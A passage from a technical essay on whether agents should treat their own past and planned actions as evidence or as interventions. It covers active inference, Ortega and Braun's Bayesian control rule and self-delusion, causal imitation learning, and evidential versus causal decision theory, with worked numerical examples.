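When the beliefs are exact, $\mathcal F_\pi$ equals $-\ln P(o_{1:t}\mid\pi)$, so a sequence gets a low score if it would have made the observations likely. The agent also computes the expected free energy $G_\pi$ of the part of the sequence still to come. It combines the two scores into a probability:

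$$Q(\pi) = \frac{E(\pi)\, e^{-\mathcal F_\pi - G_\pi}}{\sum_{\pi'} E(\pi')\, e^{-\mathcal F_{\pi'} - G_{\pi'}}}$$

Here $E(\pi)$ is a prior that can favour habitual sequences. If there are no habits, it is the same for every sequence and cancels.

Finally, the agent averages its beliefs about a state over the action sequences, which gives $Q(s_\tau) = \sum_\pi Q(s_\tau\mid\pi)\,Q(\pi)$. It takes the action with the highest total probability across the sequences. It then receives a new observation and starts again, without having recorded which action it chose.

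Part of the scoring rule is Bayes' rule. Choosing $Q(\pi)$ to minimize the total free energy gives $\ln Q(\pi) = \ln P(\pi) - \mathcal F_\pi$ plus a constant, where $P(\pi)$ is the prior probability of the sequence and $-\mathcal F_\pi$ replaces the log-likelihood. Expected free energy enters through a separate decision to make sequences with low $G$ more probable in the prior. *Active inference for action-unaware agents* notes that researchers dispute whether this choice is principled. *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* (2025) argues that standard approximation methods can handle the inference problem without expected free energy.

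Da Costa and colleagues score sequences by $G$ alone in their main text and mention $\mathcal F$ and the habit prior only in a footnote. The footnote gives the habit term as $-\log E$, apparently a slip, since that would make habitual sequences less probable. Leaving out $\mathcal F$ matters for an action-unaware agent, because that part of the score lets the agent use observations as evidence about its past actions.

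### Two rooms without a record

We return to the agent that assigned probability 0.8 to being in room L, chose "switch", and then read "R" on its sensor. This time it doesn't know which action it took, and it considers "stay" and "switch" equally likely beforehand. We set its plans aside for now.

If it stayed, the probability of reading "R" was $0.25 \times 0.8 + 0.75 \times 0.2 = 0.35$. If it switched, the probability was 0.62, the denominator in the original calculation. So

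$$P(\text{switch}\mid \text{"R"}) = \frac{0.62}{0.62 + 0.35} \approx 0.64$$

The agent would be in L with probability 0.57 if it had stayed and 0.10 if it had switched. Averaging the two gives

$$P(L) = 0.36 \times 0.57 + 0.64 \times 0.10 \approx 0.27$$

The agent correctly concludes that it is probably in R, but with 73% confidence instead of the 90% it would have with a record of its action. The agent that ignored its action had 43% confidence. If the agent that inferred its action had instead stayed and then read "R", it would still have been 73% confident that it was in R, whereas an agent with a record would have been 43% confident.

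The agent can infer which action it took only because the two actions give the readings different probabilities. If the agent had started with probability 0.5 for each room, it would have expected "R" half the time under either action and learned nothing from the reading about what it did.

Each candidate sequence now also includes the next action, so it has one past action and one future action. The agent still has a preference of 0.9 for reading "L".

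| Action already taken | Next action | $\mathcal F$ | $G$ | Probability of the sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stay | stay | 1.05 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| stay | switch | 1.05 | 1.14 | 0.17 |
| switch | stay | 0.48 | 1.59 | 0.19 |
| switch | switch | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.44 |

The free energies 1.05 and 0.48 are the negative logarithms of 0.35 and 0.62. Adding up the probabilities of the sequences by their next action gives "switch" a probability of 0.61, so the agent switches. The sequences in which it has already switched have a total probability of 0.63, slightly less than 0.64, because $G$ also affected its estimate of what it did. Without $\mathcal F$, the total would be only 0.49.

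These figures use exact inference for each sequence. Da Costa and colleagues treat the agent's beliefs about different times as independent given the sequence, and *Active inference for action-unaware agents* does the same. In the two-room case, this simplification would make the agent overconfident. Before considering its plans, it would give "switch" a probability of about 0.74 instead of 0.64. Under "stay", it would become certain that it was in L, because it knows that staying cannot change the room, and two independent beliefs can rule out a change only if both are certain of the same room. Da Costa and colleagues note that the most recent software at the time used a more accurate approximation.

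Not knowing its actions also affects how the agent learns. Suppose it doesn't yet know what "switch" and "stay" do, and learns by counting how often each action leads from one room to another. An agent with a record adds each transition to the count for the action it took. An action-unaware agent has to split each transition between the counts in proportion to the probabilities of the sequences, so after this reading nearly two thirds would go to "switch" and the rest to "stay". Even so, in the paper's small mazes the action-unaware agents eventually performed about as well as the action-aware ones.

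### The cost of considering every past

An action-unaware agent repeats its inference for each of $m$ sequences, so inferring $n$ past states takes $O(nm)$ computation, compared with $O(n)$ for an agent with a record of its actions. The larger problem is that the number of sequences grows exponentially with their length. With four possible actions, there are 64 sequences of three actions but more than a million sequences of ten. The list shrinks during the episode for an agent with a record, but not for an action-unaware agent, because the basic algorithm keeps updating even the sequences that the agent considers very improbable.

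Da Costa and colleagues suggest that an agent could stop evaluating a sequence once its expected free energy is much higher than that of the best one. They say people seem to do something similar when they abandon a line of thought that leads to a large loss. They concede that stopping early is not enough for long plans, and suggest a hierarchy of models in which slow, general plans guide fast, detailed ones. *Active inference for action-unaware agents* speculates that an agent could sample sequences according to their weights instead of checking them all.

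Not knowing one's actions need not be this expensive, however. Suppose the agent only wants to know where it is, and its actions at different times are independent with known probabilities. It can then average over the possible actions in the prediction step of the Bayes filter:

$$\bar b(s') = \sum_a P(a) \sum_s T(s,a,s')\,b(s)$$

For the two-room agent this gives $\bar b(L) = 0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.26 = 0.53$. Correcting for the reading "R" gives 0.27, the same answer as before, without the agent having to list any sequences. The work at each step grows with the number of actions, not the number of sequences they could form. The discrete algorithm needs a lot of computation because it treats whole sequences as hypotheses, so that it can join each possible past to a plan for continuing it.

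When action sequences span an episode, the agent must also know how far through the episode it is to tell which action comes next. *Active inference for action-unaware agents* therefore considers the design better suited to tasks with a fixed number of steps. An action-aware agent can plan a set number of actions ahead, however long the task turns out to be.

### A sliding block and an unknown force

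Whether an agent needs a record of its actions also depends on its goal. Baltieri and Buckley tested this with the sliding block described earlier, a standard engineering problem called the double integrator. The controller based on the separation principle receives a copy of its own commands, and it brought the block to its target as long as no outside force interfered.

Baltieri and Buckley then applied a force that the controller's model did not include. The block, which had been approaching the target, moved away from it. The controller slowed the block but did not bring it back, and its estimates of the block's position and speed became inaccurate.

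Their active inference agent has no variable for its own action. Its model describes an imaginary world in which a spring pulls the block towards the target and a damper slows it down. The agent predicts the sensations it would have in that world, and acts to make them come true. In their notation, $y$, $y'$ and $y''$ are the sensed position, speed and acceleration, $\mu$, $\mu'$ and $\mu''$ are the agent's estimates of them, and the $\pi$ terms are weights, not action sequences:

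$$\dot a = -\pi_z(y-\mu) - \pi_{z'}(y'-\mu') - \pi_{z''}(y''-\mu'')$$

The agent reached the target even though its estimates of position and speed were very inaccurate. When Baltieri and Buckley applied the unknown force, the agent compensated and kept the block at the target.

This is because the equation gives the rate at which the agent's push changes, so the push is the sum of past errors. If a steady wind holds the block off its target, the position error persists and the push grows until it cancels the wind. Engineers call this integral control. The accumulated errors in speed and acceleration supply the other two parts of a PID (proportional–integral–derivative) controller, a very common industrial design. Baltieri and Buckley point out that bacteria rely on integral feedback when they adapt to chemicals around them. *Collective behavior from surprise minimization* (Heins, Millidge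 and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar rule to simulate animals that move in groups. Each simulated animal expects its distance from its neighbours to return to a certain value, and it turns towards or away from them to make that happen.

The comparison doesn't show that the agent was robust *because* it lacked a record of its commands. Baltieri and Buckley acknowledge that the other controller had no integral action and that engineers can add it. The active inference agent also sensed acceleration, while the other controller sensed only position and speed. Baltieri and Buckley write that this kind of filter cannot estimate unknown inputs, but engineers often estimate an unknown steady force by treating it as another hidden state. A record of commands then helps, because the filter can subtract the agent's own push and attribute the remaining acceleration to the wind.

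The experiment shows that an agent can control something well without knowing its own commands or estimating the state accurately. Baltieri and Buckley argue that action in this framework requires some inaccuracy, because if the agent's predictions matched its sensations perfectly, no error would remain to drive a movement. Depending on how much weight it gives to its senses, the agent can track the world without acting on it, pursue its goal while largely disregarding what it senses, or do something in between. This approach may be enough to keep a block at its target, but it is less suitable for an agent that has to know which floor of the building it is on before it can choose where to go.

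### Is a prediction already an efference copy?

An obvious objection is that a brain that predicts how a straightened elbow will feel already has information about the movement it is about to make. If the brain uses that information to interpret its senses, the information seems to be an efference copy, even if it isn't called one.

Adams and colleagues accept that the brain's predictions of what a movement will look and feel like can count as corollary discharge, but they disagree with the conventional account of how the brain obtains them. In that account, the brain copies a command expressed in terms of muscles and has to translate it into expected sensations. Adams and colleagues propose that one model produces the predictions for the muscles and for the other senses, so no translation is necessary. When Sommer and Wurtz silenced a relay in the thalamus, their monkeys missed the second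 target. This suggests that information about an eye movement has to reach the frontal cortex, but it doesn't settle which account is right, because that information could be a copied command or a prediction.

The same point could be used to defend action-aware agents, since they may remember only proprioceptive predictions. *Active inference for action-unaware agents* replies that the standard theory does not store those predictions either, and that storing them makes them close to an efference copy.

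The reply fairly describes the standard theory, but it doesn't explain why a planning agent should forget what it decided. The case for reflexes argues only against copying muscle commands, not against remembering a decision such as "go to the other room", which the agent made before any muscle was involved. Even an imperfect memory would help. Suppose the two-room agent remembers only that it was 90% likely to choose "switch". Using that as its prior, it concludes after reading "R" that it switched with probability 0.94 and is in L with probability 0.13. With a full record, its probability of being in L would have been 0.10.

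## Treating one's own actions as interventions

An agent with a full record of its actions still has to decide what to infer from it. Ortega and Braun (2008) argue in *A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting* that an agent should learn from the effects of its actions and never from the fact that it chose them. On this view, the two-room agent should use its choice of "switch" to interpret its next sensor reading, but should learn nothing from the choice before that reading arrives.

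Ortega and Braun think an agent's past actions are like a data point that a statistician simulates. She fits a Bayesian model to one observed point and uses the model to simulate a second. She would not count the second point as new data about the source, because it only reflects what she already believes. If the source then produces a third point that depends on the second, she needs the second point to interpret the third, but the second point alone is still not evidence about the source.

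### The prize and the frog

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, show what goes wrong when an agent does learn from its own choices. One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, with equal probability. Let $\theta$ be the box with the prize, $a$ the box that someone opens, and $o$ what they find. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. Someone who watches the expert for long enough will learn this model:

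$$P(\theta) = \tfrac12, \qquad P(a\mid\theta) = \begin{cases}1 & a=\theta\\ 0 & a\neq\theta\end{cases}, \qquad P(\text{prize}\mid\theta,a) = \begin{cases}1 & a=\theta\\ 0 & a\neq\theta\end{cases}$$

The model works well for a spectator. Before the expert moves, the spectator gives each box a probability of one half. When the expert opens box 1, the spectator infers that the prize is there and correctly predicts it with certainty.

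Now an agent uses the same model to choose a box itself, and nobody tells it where the prize is. The model gives each box a probability of one half, so the agent picks at random. Suppose it picks box 1. If it conditions on its pick, it gets

$$P(\theta=1\mid a=1) = \frac{1\times\frac12}{1\times\frac12 + 0\times\frac12} = 1$$

The agent is certain that it will find the prize, and it would have been equally certain if it had picked box 2, but it will find the frog half the time. Ortega and colleagues call this mistake *self-delusion*. The agent cannot correct its belief when it looks in the box and sees the frog, because it gave the frog a probability of zero, and applying Bayes' rule would mean dividing zero by zero.

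If the agent treats its pick as an intervention, its belief about the prize stays where it was:

$$P(\text{prize}\mid do(a=1)) = \sum_\theta P(\text{prize}\mid\theta,a=1)\,P(\theta) = 1\times\tfrac12 + 0\times\tfrac12 = \tfrac12$$

When it opens the box and finds a frog, it concludes that the prize is in box 2. The two ways of updating differ in a single factor:

$$\text{conditioning:}\quad P(\theta\mid a,o)\;\propto\;P(\theta)\;P(a\mid\theta)\;P(o\mid\theta,a)$$

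$$\text{intervening:}\quad P(\theta\mid do(a),o)\;\propto\;P(\theta)\;P(o\mid\theta,a)$$

The intervention drops $P(a\mid\theta)$, the evidence the choice provides about the hidden state. It keeps the action in $P(o\mid\theta,a)$, because the agent needs to know which box it opened to learn anything from the frog. This differs from action-ignoring inference, which leaves the action out altogether.

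In this example, $P(a\mid\theta)$ describes the expert, who knew where the prize was. It is false of the agent, which picks box 1 with probability one half wherever the prize is. If the agent used that probability in Bayes' rule, conditioning on its choice would also leave its belief at one half. The example therefore shows that an agent deludes itself when it interprets its own guess as if an informed expert had made it, not that conditioning on one's own actions is always a mistake.

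### How the error grows

Over many steps, self-delusion can keep an agent from learning what its observations would otherwise teach it. Ortega and colleagues use a slot machine with five arms. The best arm pays out with probability 0.75 and the others with probability 0.25. An expert who knows the best arm pulls it with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. An agent that doesn't know the best arm imitates this expert, and happens to pull arm 1 first. This is its probability that arm 1 is the best:

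| | Before the pull | After the pull, before the result | After no reward | After a reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditioning | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.82 |
| Intervening | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.43 |

If arm 1 gives no reward, the conditioning agent becomes more confident that arm 1 is the best arm. Conditioning on the pull multiplies the odds of arm 1 over any other arm by 0.6/0.1 = 6, while conditioning on the missing reward only divides them by 3. Each unrewarded pull therefore doubles the odds, so the agent can become convinced that an arm is the best even if it never gives a reward.

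Ortega and colleagues show three runs of 20 pulls for each kind of agent. The conditioning agent settled on a wrong arm in two of its runs, and in one of those it pulled the same wrong arm 19 times and received five rewards. The intervening agent tried several arms in every run and mostly pulled the best one by the end. Three runs would be weak evidence on their own, but the calculation of the odds explains the results.

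An earlier simulation, in Ortega and Braun's *A Bayesian Rule for Adaptive Control based on Causal Interventions* (2009), had a similar result. The agent was in one of two worlds, each with its own expert. The conditioning agent sometimes became convinced that it was in the wrong world and stayed convinced, while the intervening agent always identified the right one. A typical action favoured one world over the other by a factor of 9, and a typical observation by a factor of only 1.5.

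Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues (2022) generalize this point in *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference*. The delusion is larger when more of the evidence about the hidden state comes from the expert's choices than from the world's responses, for example because the expert is consistent and the world is noisy. They give the example of a self-driving car that learned from human drivers who had heard the weather forecast and slowed down when they expected ice. The car has no forecast, so if it treats its own speed as evidence, it may conclude from driving fast that there is no ice.

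### The rule for many steps

The remedy for a single choice extends to a sequence. Suppose that the hidden state $\theta$ stays fixed, and let $o_t$ be the observation that follows action $a_t$. The agent chooses its next action with probability

$$P(a_{t+1}\mid do(a_{1:t}),o_{1:t}) = \sum_\theta P(a_{t+1}\mid\theta,a_{1:t},o_{1:t})\;P(\theta\mid do(a_{1:t}),o_{1:t})$$

The first factor is what the expert would do if $\theta$ were the true state. The second is the agent's belief, which it updates only when it makes an observation:

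$$P(\theta\mid do(a_{1:t}),o_{1:t})\;\propto\;P(o_t\mid\theta,a_{1:t},o_{1:t-1})\;P(\theta\mid do(a_{1:t-1}),o_{1:t-1})$$

Ortega and Braun call this the Bayesian control rule. Under this rule, after one unrewarded pull of arm 1, the agent pulls that arm again with probability 0.14, down from 0.20. An agent that conditions on its own action would pull it again with probability 0.27.

Instead of computing the sum, the agent can draw one hypothesis $\theta$ at random according to its current belief and act as the expert would if that hypothesis were true. It then takes each action with exactly the probability given by the sum above. This procedure is called *Thompson sampling*. *Generalized Thompson sampling for sequential decision-making and causal inference* (Ortega and Braun, 2013) traces it to a 1933 paper about drug trials. If a doctor thinks drug A has a 70% chance of being better than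 drug B, the doctor gives A to about 70% of the next patients, so the trial still collects some evidence on B in case A's lead was luck.

Statisticians had mostly treated Thompson sampling as a rule of thumb. Ortega and Braun derive it as the behaviour of the agent that stays closest, on average, to the expert for the true but unknown environment, given that the agent's own past actions are interventions. They also prove that the agent's behaviour converges to that expert's under two conditions. Roughly, the agent must be able to recover from early mistakes, and the experts for two hypotheses must act alike if the agent cannot tell the hypotheses apart while following one of those experts.

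The rule treats the next action as a random variable until the agent draws it, and as an intervention afterwards. The causal agent that Everitt and colleagues define does almost the reverse, treating the action it is about to take as an intervention and its past actions as evidence. An agent that follows the rule draws a new hypothesis at every step instead of planning its actions, which can make it very slow. Ortega and Braun describe two possible environments, one that gives a reward after $k$ consecutive moves of type A and one that gives a reward after $k$ consecutive moves of type B. An agent that plans ahead tries $k$ A's, and if it gets no reward, it knows that it needs B's. An agent that follows the rule chooses between A and B at random until it makes the same move $k$ times in a row, which takes about $2^k$ steps. For $k = 10$, that is about 1,000 steps instead of at most 20.

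The agent could avoid this by keeping each hypothesis for several steps, although Ortega and Braun note that doing so can fail when the environment changes over time. In easier problems the loss is modest. On simulated slot machines with ten arms, the rule earned less at first than Gittins indices, a standard optimal method for such problems, but eventually did as well. The Gittins indices took several hours to compute in advance.

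### Why control engineers rarely meet the problem

Ortega and Braun acknowledge that nearly all adaptive control methods condition on actions without any special treatment of causality, and that this works. The methods work because the engineer's model, such as a POMDP, assigns no probability to the action. The action is only an index that selects a distribution, so there is no $P(a\mid\theta)$ to drop, and conditioning gives the interventional answer automatically.

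Statisticians can set up decisions in the same way. *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality* (Dawid, 2020) uses the example of someone with a headache deciding whether to take aspirin. The decision has no probability distribution, but the person has one distribution for how long the headache will last with aspirin and another for how long it will last without. They pick the option whose distribution they prefer.

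The difficulty arises when the distributions come from watching someone else. Dawid therefore distinguishes an *observational regime*, in which some outside process chooses the treatment, from *interventional regimes*, in which the decision-maker sets it. Observational data apply to interventional regimes only under further assumptions. The simplest is that the outcome depends on which treatment the patient received, not on how it was chosen. The prize-or-frog example violates this assumption, because box 1 contains the prize every time the expert opens it but only half the time when an uninformed agent does.

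*Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) argues that reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error, is already causal, but notes that some newer methods learn from recordings of an unknown policy, like a statistician working with observational data. *Do-JEPA* (2026) makes a similar point about world models, which are networks that learn to predict what happens next and that planners use to compare actions. Such a network learns what *did* happen after each action in its training data, but the planner uses it to predict what *would* happen if it took that action. If a hidden cause influenced both the recorded actions and their outcomes, the two can differ, and the network's prediction error does not reveal the difference.

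A language model is also a sequence model, and it produces part of the sequence it reads. Ortega and colleagues treat the user's words as observations and the model's own words as actions. They imagine a fast-food assistant that guesses that cheeseburgers are on the menu and then takes its own sentence as evidence that they are. The mechanism is the same as with the boxes. People who wrote such sentences in the training data had usually seen the menu, so the model learns to treat the sentence as evidence even when the sentence is its own guess. How often trained systems make this mistake is an empirical question.

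### Factual and counterfactual training signals

A network that has only learned to predict sequences has no separate factor $P(a\mid\theta)$ that an engineer could delete. Ortega and colleagues instead propose training it so that its ordinary predictions are already the interventional ones. Each training episode goes as follows:

1. The trainer draws a hidden state $\theta$ and shows it to an expert, but not to the network.
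2. The network assigns a probability to each action the expert might take, and then samples its own action from those probabilities.
3. The expert reveals what it would have done in the same situation. The network's penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the expert's action. This is the *counterfactual* signal, since the expert's action never takes place.
4. The environment responds to the network's own action. The network's penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the observation that follows. This is the *factual* signal.
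5. The network's action and the observation become part of the history, the trainer discards the expert's action, and the cycle repeats.

In recordings of the expert, every episode in which the expert opens box 1 ends with a prize, so a network trained on them learns to expect one. In the procedure above, the network opens box 1 equally often whether the prize is there or not. Half of the episodes in which it opens box 1 therefore end with a frog, and by fitting this data the network learns that the probability of a prize is one half, without an explicit $do$ operation. Because the network's own actions were independent of $\theta$ given the history, conditioning on them is equivalent to intervening on them.

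The procedure resembles an older method, DAgger, in which an expert also corrects a learner in situations the learner has reached by itself. But DAgger addresses a different problem, in which small errors lead an imitator into situations the expert never visited. A perfect imitator wouldn't have that problem, but self-delusion remains no matter how accurately the network predicts the expert or how much data it has.

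The method is harder to apply to language models. How a word should be treated depends on whether the user or the model wrote it, so Ortega and colleagues recommend thinking of $x$ and $do(x)$ as different symbols. This increases the number of possible histories of three binary symbols from 8 to 64. The trainer cannot know in advance who will write which part of a conversation, so they would have to train the model on each word both as the user's and as its own.

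### The causal structure must be known

To delete the right factor, an agent has to know which variables influence which others. Suppose a host waits for someone to choose a box and then puts the prize in it. A spectator would see that the chosen box always contains the prize, just as with the expert. But now the choice determines where the prize is, so $P(\theta=1\mid do(a=1))$ is 1 instead of one half. The spectator could never tell the two cases apart just by watching.

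An agent can sometimes find out by acting. In their 2013 paper, Ortega and Braun describe a device with a green and a red light that tend to be on together. Either green influences red or red influences green, and the two hypotheses start out equally likely. Under both, the first light is on half the time, and when it is on, the second is on with probability 3/4. Seeing both lights on leaves the hypotheses tied. But if the agent switches the green light on itself and the red one is then on, the probability that green influences red becomes

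$$\frac{\frac34\times\frac12}{\frac34\times\frac12+\frac12\times\frac12} = \frac35$$

This only partly removes the limitation, because the agent still needs a list of possible structures and has to know that flipping the switch was an intervention.

The problem is more serious when the agent has only recordings of an expert and cannot ask for corrections. Ortega and colleagues described this case as an open problem in 2021. If the network samples a different action from the recorded one, the recording doesn't show what would have happened next. The trainer cannot switch to another recording that begins with the network's action, because the hidden state may have been different in that one. More recordings do not help, since the hidden state influenced the expert's choices in all of them.

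Vuorio and colleagues prove that recordings can suffice under strong assumptions. The hidden state must stay fixed within each recording, and the expert must try every action in every situation infinitely often. For each recording, the imitator can then work out separately how the world responded and how the expert behaved. Once it acts, it compares the world's responses with those in the recordings and imitates the expert from the ones that match. Since no real recording is infinite, in their practical method the imitator first explores the environment and learns to infer the hidden state from what it finds.

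*Confounded Causal Imitation Learning with Instrumental Variables* (2025) addresses a hidden cause that affects several actions in a row by looking for an instrumental variable. This variable must be related to the situation the expert responds to, unrelated to the hidden cause, and able to affect the expert's action only through that situation. The learner then doesn't need to observe the hidden cause, but it still depends on assumptions about how the variables are connected.

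An imitator with the wrong causal structure can also misread other signals. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) describes a driver who brakes for a hazard, and braking turns on a light on the dashboard. An imitator may learn to brake whenever the light is already on. In *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026), a gust of wind deflects a compass and makes the expert turn, and an imitator that cannot observe the wind mistakes the compass reading for the reason to turn.

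The agent can also be wrong about what influences its choices. Treating an action as an intervention assumes that nothing hidden affects the choice. If something does, as when the magnetic field disturbed the two-room agent's controller, then $P(a\mid\theta)$ describes the agent itself, and treating its command as an intervention discards evidence about $\theta$.

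## Treating one's own actions, including planned ones, as evidence

When a magnetic field in room L makes the two-room agent more likely to choose "switch", the choice is evidence that the agent is in L. An agent following *evidential decision theory* uses such evidence while it is still choosing. It supposes that it takes each option in turn, updates its beliefs as it would on any other evidence, and picks the option with the best expected outcome. An agent following *causal decision theory* compares options only by what they would cause.

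The philosopher Richard Jeffrey set out the evidential theory in his 1965 book *The Logic of Decision*. In Jeffrey's *Decision*, a later chapter on the subject, a person's choices belong to the same space of possible events as the rest of nature, so the person can assign probabilities to them and update on them. If $u(e)$ is the value of an outcome $e$, the two theories score an action $a$ by

$$V_{\text{evidential}}(a) = \sum_s P(s\mid a)\sum_e P(e\mid s,a)\,u(e)$$

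$$V_{\text{causal}}(a) = \sum_s P(s)\sum_e P(e\mid s,a)\,u(e)$$

The formulas differ only in how they weight the hidden states. An evidential agent uses $P(s\mid a)$, its belief about the state given that it takes the action, and a causal agent uses $P(s)$.

Agents that follow different theories can hold different beliefs and still make the same choice. Suppose the two-room agent wants to end up in R. If it reasons evidentially, it expects to be there with probability 0.81 after switching and 0.30 after staying. If it reasons causally, the probabilities are 0.74 and 0.20. It switches either way. Weirich (2015), in a review of Arif Ahmed's book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, notes that good effects and good news go together in most cases. The dispute between evidential and causal theories is about the exceptions.

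### Good news and good effects

Jeffrey takes such a case from the statistician R. A. Fisher, who in the 1950s urged scientists to consider whether a gene might both incline people to smoke and give them lung cancer. Imagine that this is true and that smoking itself is harmless. A smoker has a 0.3 chance of carrying the bad version of the gene. Carriers continue smoking with probability 0.9 and get cancer with probability 0.2. For everyone else, the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.01. Then

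$$P(\text{cancer}\mid\text{continue}) = \frac{0.3\times0.9\times0.2 + 0.7\times0.5\times0.01}{0.3\times0.9+0.7\times0.5} \approx 0.093$$

and the same calculation for quitting gives 0.025. With the values Jeffrey assigns to smoking and to health, quitting comes out ahead by 1.8 units. But quitting does nothing for the smoker's health in this story. If the smoker found out which version of the gene they had, continuing would come out ahead whichever it was, by 4.2 units for carriers and 4.96 for the rest.

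To a causal decision theorist, this shows what is wrong with the evidential theory, because the smoker gives up a pleasure in exchange for a reassuring sign. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* illustrates the general point with a coin of unknown bias. If the first toss lands heads, the second is more likely to land heads too, but the first toss did not affect the second. Similarly, an action can be evidence of a good outcome without helping to produce it, and according to the entry, a good decision aims at the outcome itself.

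Ahmed (2021), in *Evidential Decision Theory*, defends choosing options that are evidence of something good but do not cause it. He argues that decisions have causes like anything else in the body, and compares them to digestion. They do not come from some part of a person that can intervene in the world without being subject to it. He thinks only evidential decision theory takes full account of this. He also judges future options the same way as present ones, which matters for an agent with a plan.

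The comparison with digestion is a good reason to believe that one's choices can be evidence, but a weaker reason to choose *for the sake of* that evidence. For example, a smoker could agree that continuing to smoke would be bad news about their genes, update their beliefs accordingly, and still see no point in quitting.

The evidential theory has a practical advantage because it needs only probabilities, whereas a causal agent must also know what influences what. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, a textbook chapter, adds that causal theorists have to say that a rational agent sometimes picks a less desirable act over a more desirable one. A causal theorist can answer that "desirable" here just means "good to hear about".

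### Three rules for a sequence of actions

The agent in these examples acts only once. An agent that acts repeatedly also has past actions and a plan, and it has to decide which of these to treat as evidence. Everitt and colleagues extended both theories to this setting.

In their model, a hidden state $s$ stays fixed throughout and can influence every action the agent takes and everything it perceives. Write $h$ for the history before time $t$ and $h_i$ for the history before an earlier time $i$. The agent's model $\mu$ gives the probability of a hidden state together with a history:

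$$\mu(s,h) = \mu(s)\prod_{i<t}\mu(a_i\mid s,h_i)\;\mu(e_i\mid s,h_i,a_i)$$

The factor $\mu(a_i\mid s,h_i)$ is what a POMDP lacks. It is the agent's estimate of how likely it is to take an action in each hidden state, and it must never be zero, since the agent could not otherwise condition on the action. With $m$ for the last time step the agent cares about and $\pi_{t:m}$ for its policy from now until then, the three rules use these beliefs:

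| Agent | Belief about the hidden state | Own actions it counts as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | $\mu(s\mid h)$ | past |
| Action-evidential | $\mu(s\mid h,a_t)$ | past and next |
| Policy-evidential | $\mu(s\mid h,\pi_{t:m})$ | past, next and planned |

Each agent values a plan by using its own belief to predict the next percept, adding that percept's utility to the value of what follows, and repeating this up to time $m$. The plan must also be one that the agent will still want to follow at every later step, which Everitt and colleagues call time consistency.

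Even the causal agent keeps the factors that Ortega and Braun delete for past actions. Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, suggests that giving actions probabilities, as Jeffrey does, suits sequential problems because an option can begin as a consequence of earlier choices, become the act under consideration, and end up as part of the state of the world, and the agent can update its probabilities at each change.

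With the magnetic field, the causal agent predicts that if it switches, it will be in L with probability 0.26. Once it has switched, and before it looks at its sensor, it counts the switch as evidence and revises this to 0.19, the number the action-evidential agent uses both before and after switching. The causal agent could have foreseen this revision. It does learn something when it finds out which choice it made, because the 0.80 it started with was an average over both choices, 0.89 for switching and 0.70 for staying. But it seems odd to plan with a probability that one expects to drop as soon as one has acted.

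### What a plan adds

Everitt and colleagues prove two results about the three rules. Their Proposition 10 writes out what each agent expects to perceive next:

$$\text{causal:}\quad \sum_s \mu(s\mid h)\;\mu(e_t\mid s,h,a_t)$$

$$\text{action-evidential:}\quad \sum_s \mu(s\mid h,a_t)\;\mu(e_t\mid s,h,a_t)$$

$$\text{policy-evidential:}\quad \sum_s \mu(s\mid h,\pi_{t:m})\;\mu(e_t\mid s,h,\pi_{t:m})$$

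The causal and action-evidential agents make the same prediction from any given hidden state, so they can disagree only about how likely each state is. If they know the hidden state, they agree.

The policy-evidential agent can disagree with them even then, because what it perceives next will influence what it does later. Suppose it knows the hidden state and there is a 0.5 chance of rain. By its own estimate, it will take an umbrella with probability 0.9 if it rains and 0.1 if it doesn't. Now it conditions on the plan "never take the umbrella". That plan fits its usual behaviour in dry weather much better than in wet weather, so the probability of rain falls to

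$$\frac{0.5\times0.1}{0.5\times0.1+0.5\times0.9} = 0.1$$

Everitt and colleagues argue that the agent usually could not keep the rain away by planning to behave strangely when it rains, because of time consistency. If it did rain, the agent would want the umbrella, so it cannot count on following the plan "never take the umbrella". With the plan "take the umbrella if it rains and leave it otherwise", the probability of rain stays at 0.5.

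One might expect the causal theory to split in two as well, with one agent that intervenes on its next action and another that intervenes on its whole policy. Proposition 7 shows that both would expect the same next percept. If the agent intervenes on its whole policy, the factors for its own actions drop out, which leaves

$$\sum_s \mu(s\mid h)\;\mu(e_t\mid s,h,a_t)\sum_{e_{t+1:m}}\;\prod_{i=t+1}^{m}\mu(e_i\mid s,h_i,a_i)$$

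The inner sum runs over everything the agent might perceive later, so it equals one, and what remains is the causal agent's ordinary prediction. The same cancellation keeps a POMDP agent's plan from changing its belief about the present. The agent's later actions still affect the value of its plan through their consequences, but they don't change its prediction of a percept that arrives before them unless the agent treats them as evidence.

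### A kitten and a doctor

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the rules with a parasite that makes its hosts fond of cats. The story has the same structure as Fisher's gene example, but they prefer it because we now know that smoking causes cancer.

In the simplest version, someone hands the agent a kitten. The agent has a 0.5 chance of having the parasite, and it pets the kitten with probability 0.8 if infected and 0.2 if healthy. Petting is worth 1 and the illness costs 10. The evidential values are

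$$V(\text{pet}) = 0.8\times(-9)+0.2\times1 = -7, \qquad V(\text{don't pet}) = 0.2\times(-10) = -2$$

so an evidential agent leaves the kitten alone. A causal agent keeps its belief at 0.5 whatever it does. It values petting at −4 and not petting at −5, so it pets the kitten.

The causal agent's answer depends on what the modeller counts as the hidden state. Everitt and colleagues show how to rewrite any such model with a single hidden state while preserving the probabilities of all actions and percepts. When the kitten problem is rewritten this way, illness appears to occur by chance, with probability 0.8 after petting and 0.2 otherwise. The evidential values are still −7 for petting and −2 for not petting, but the causal agent now calculates the same values and refuses to pet the kitten. It can tell that petting is harmless only if its model represents the parasite as a separate cause. How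 to divide a model's uncertainty between hidden states and chance is an open problem, according to Everitt and colleagues.

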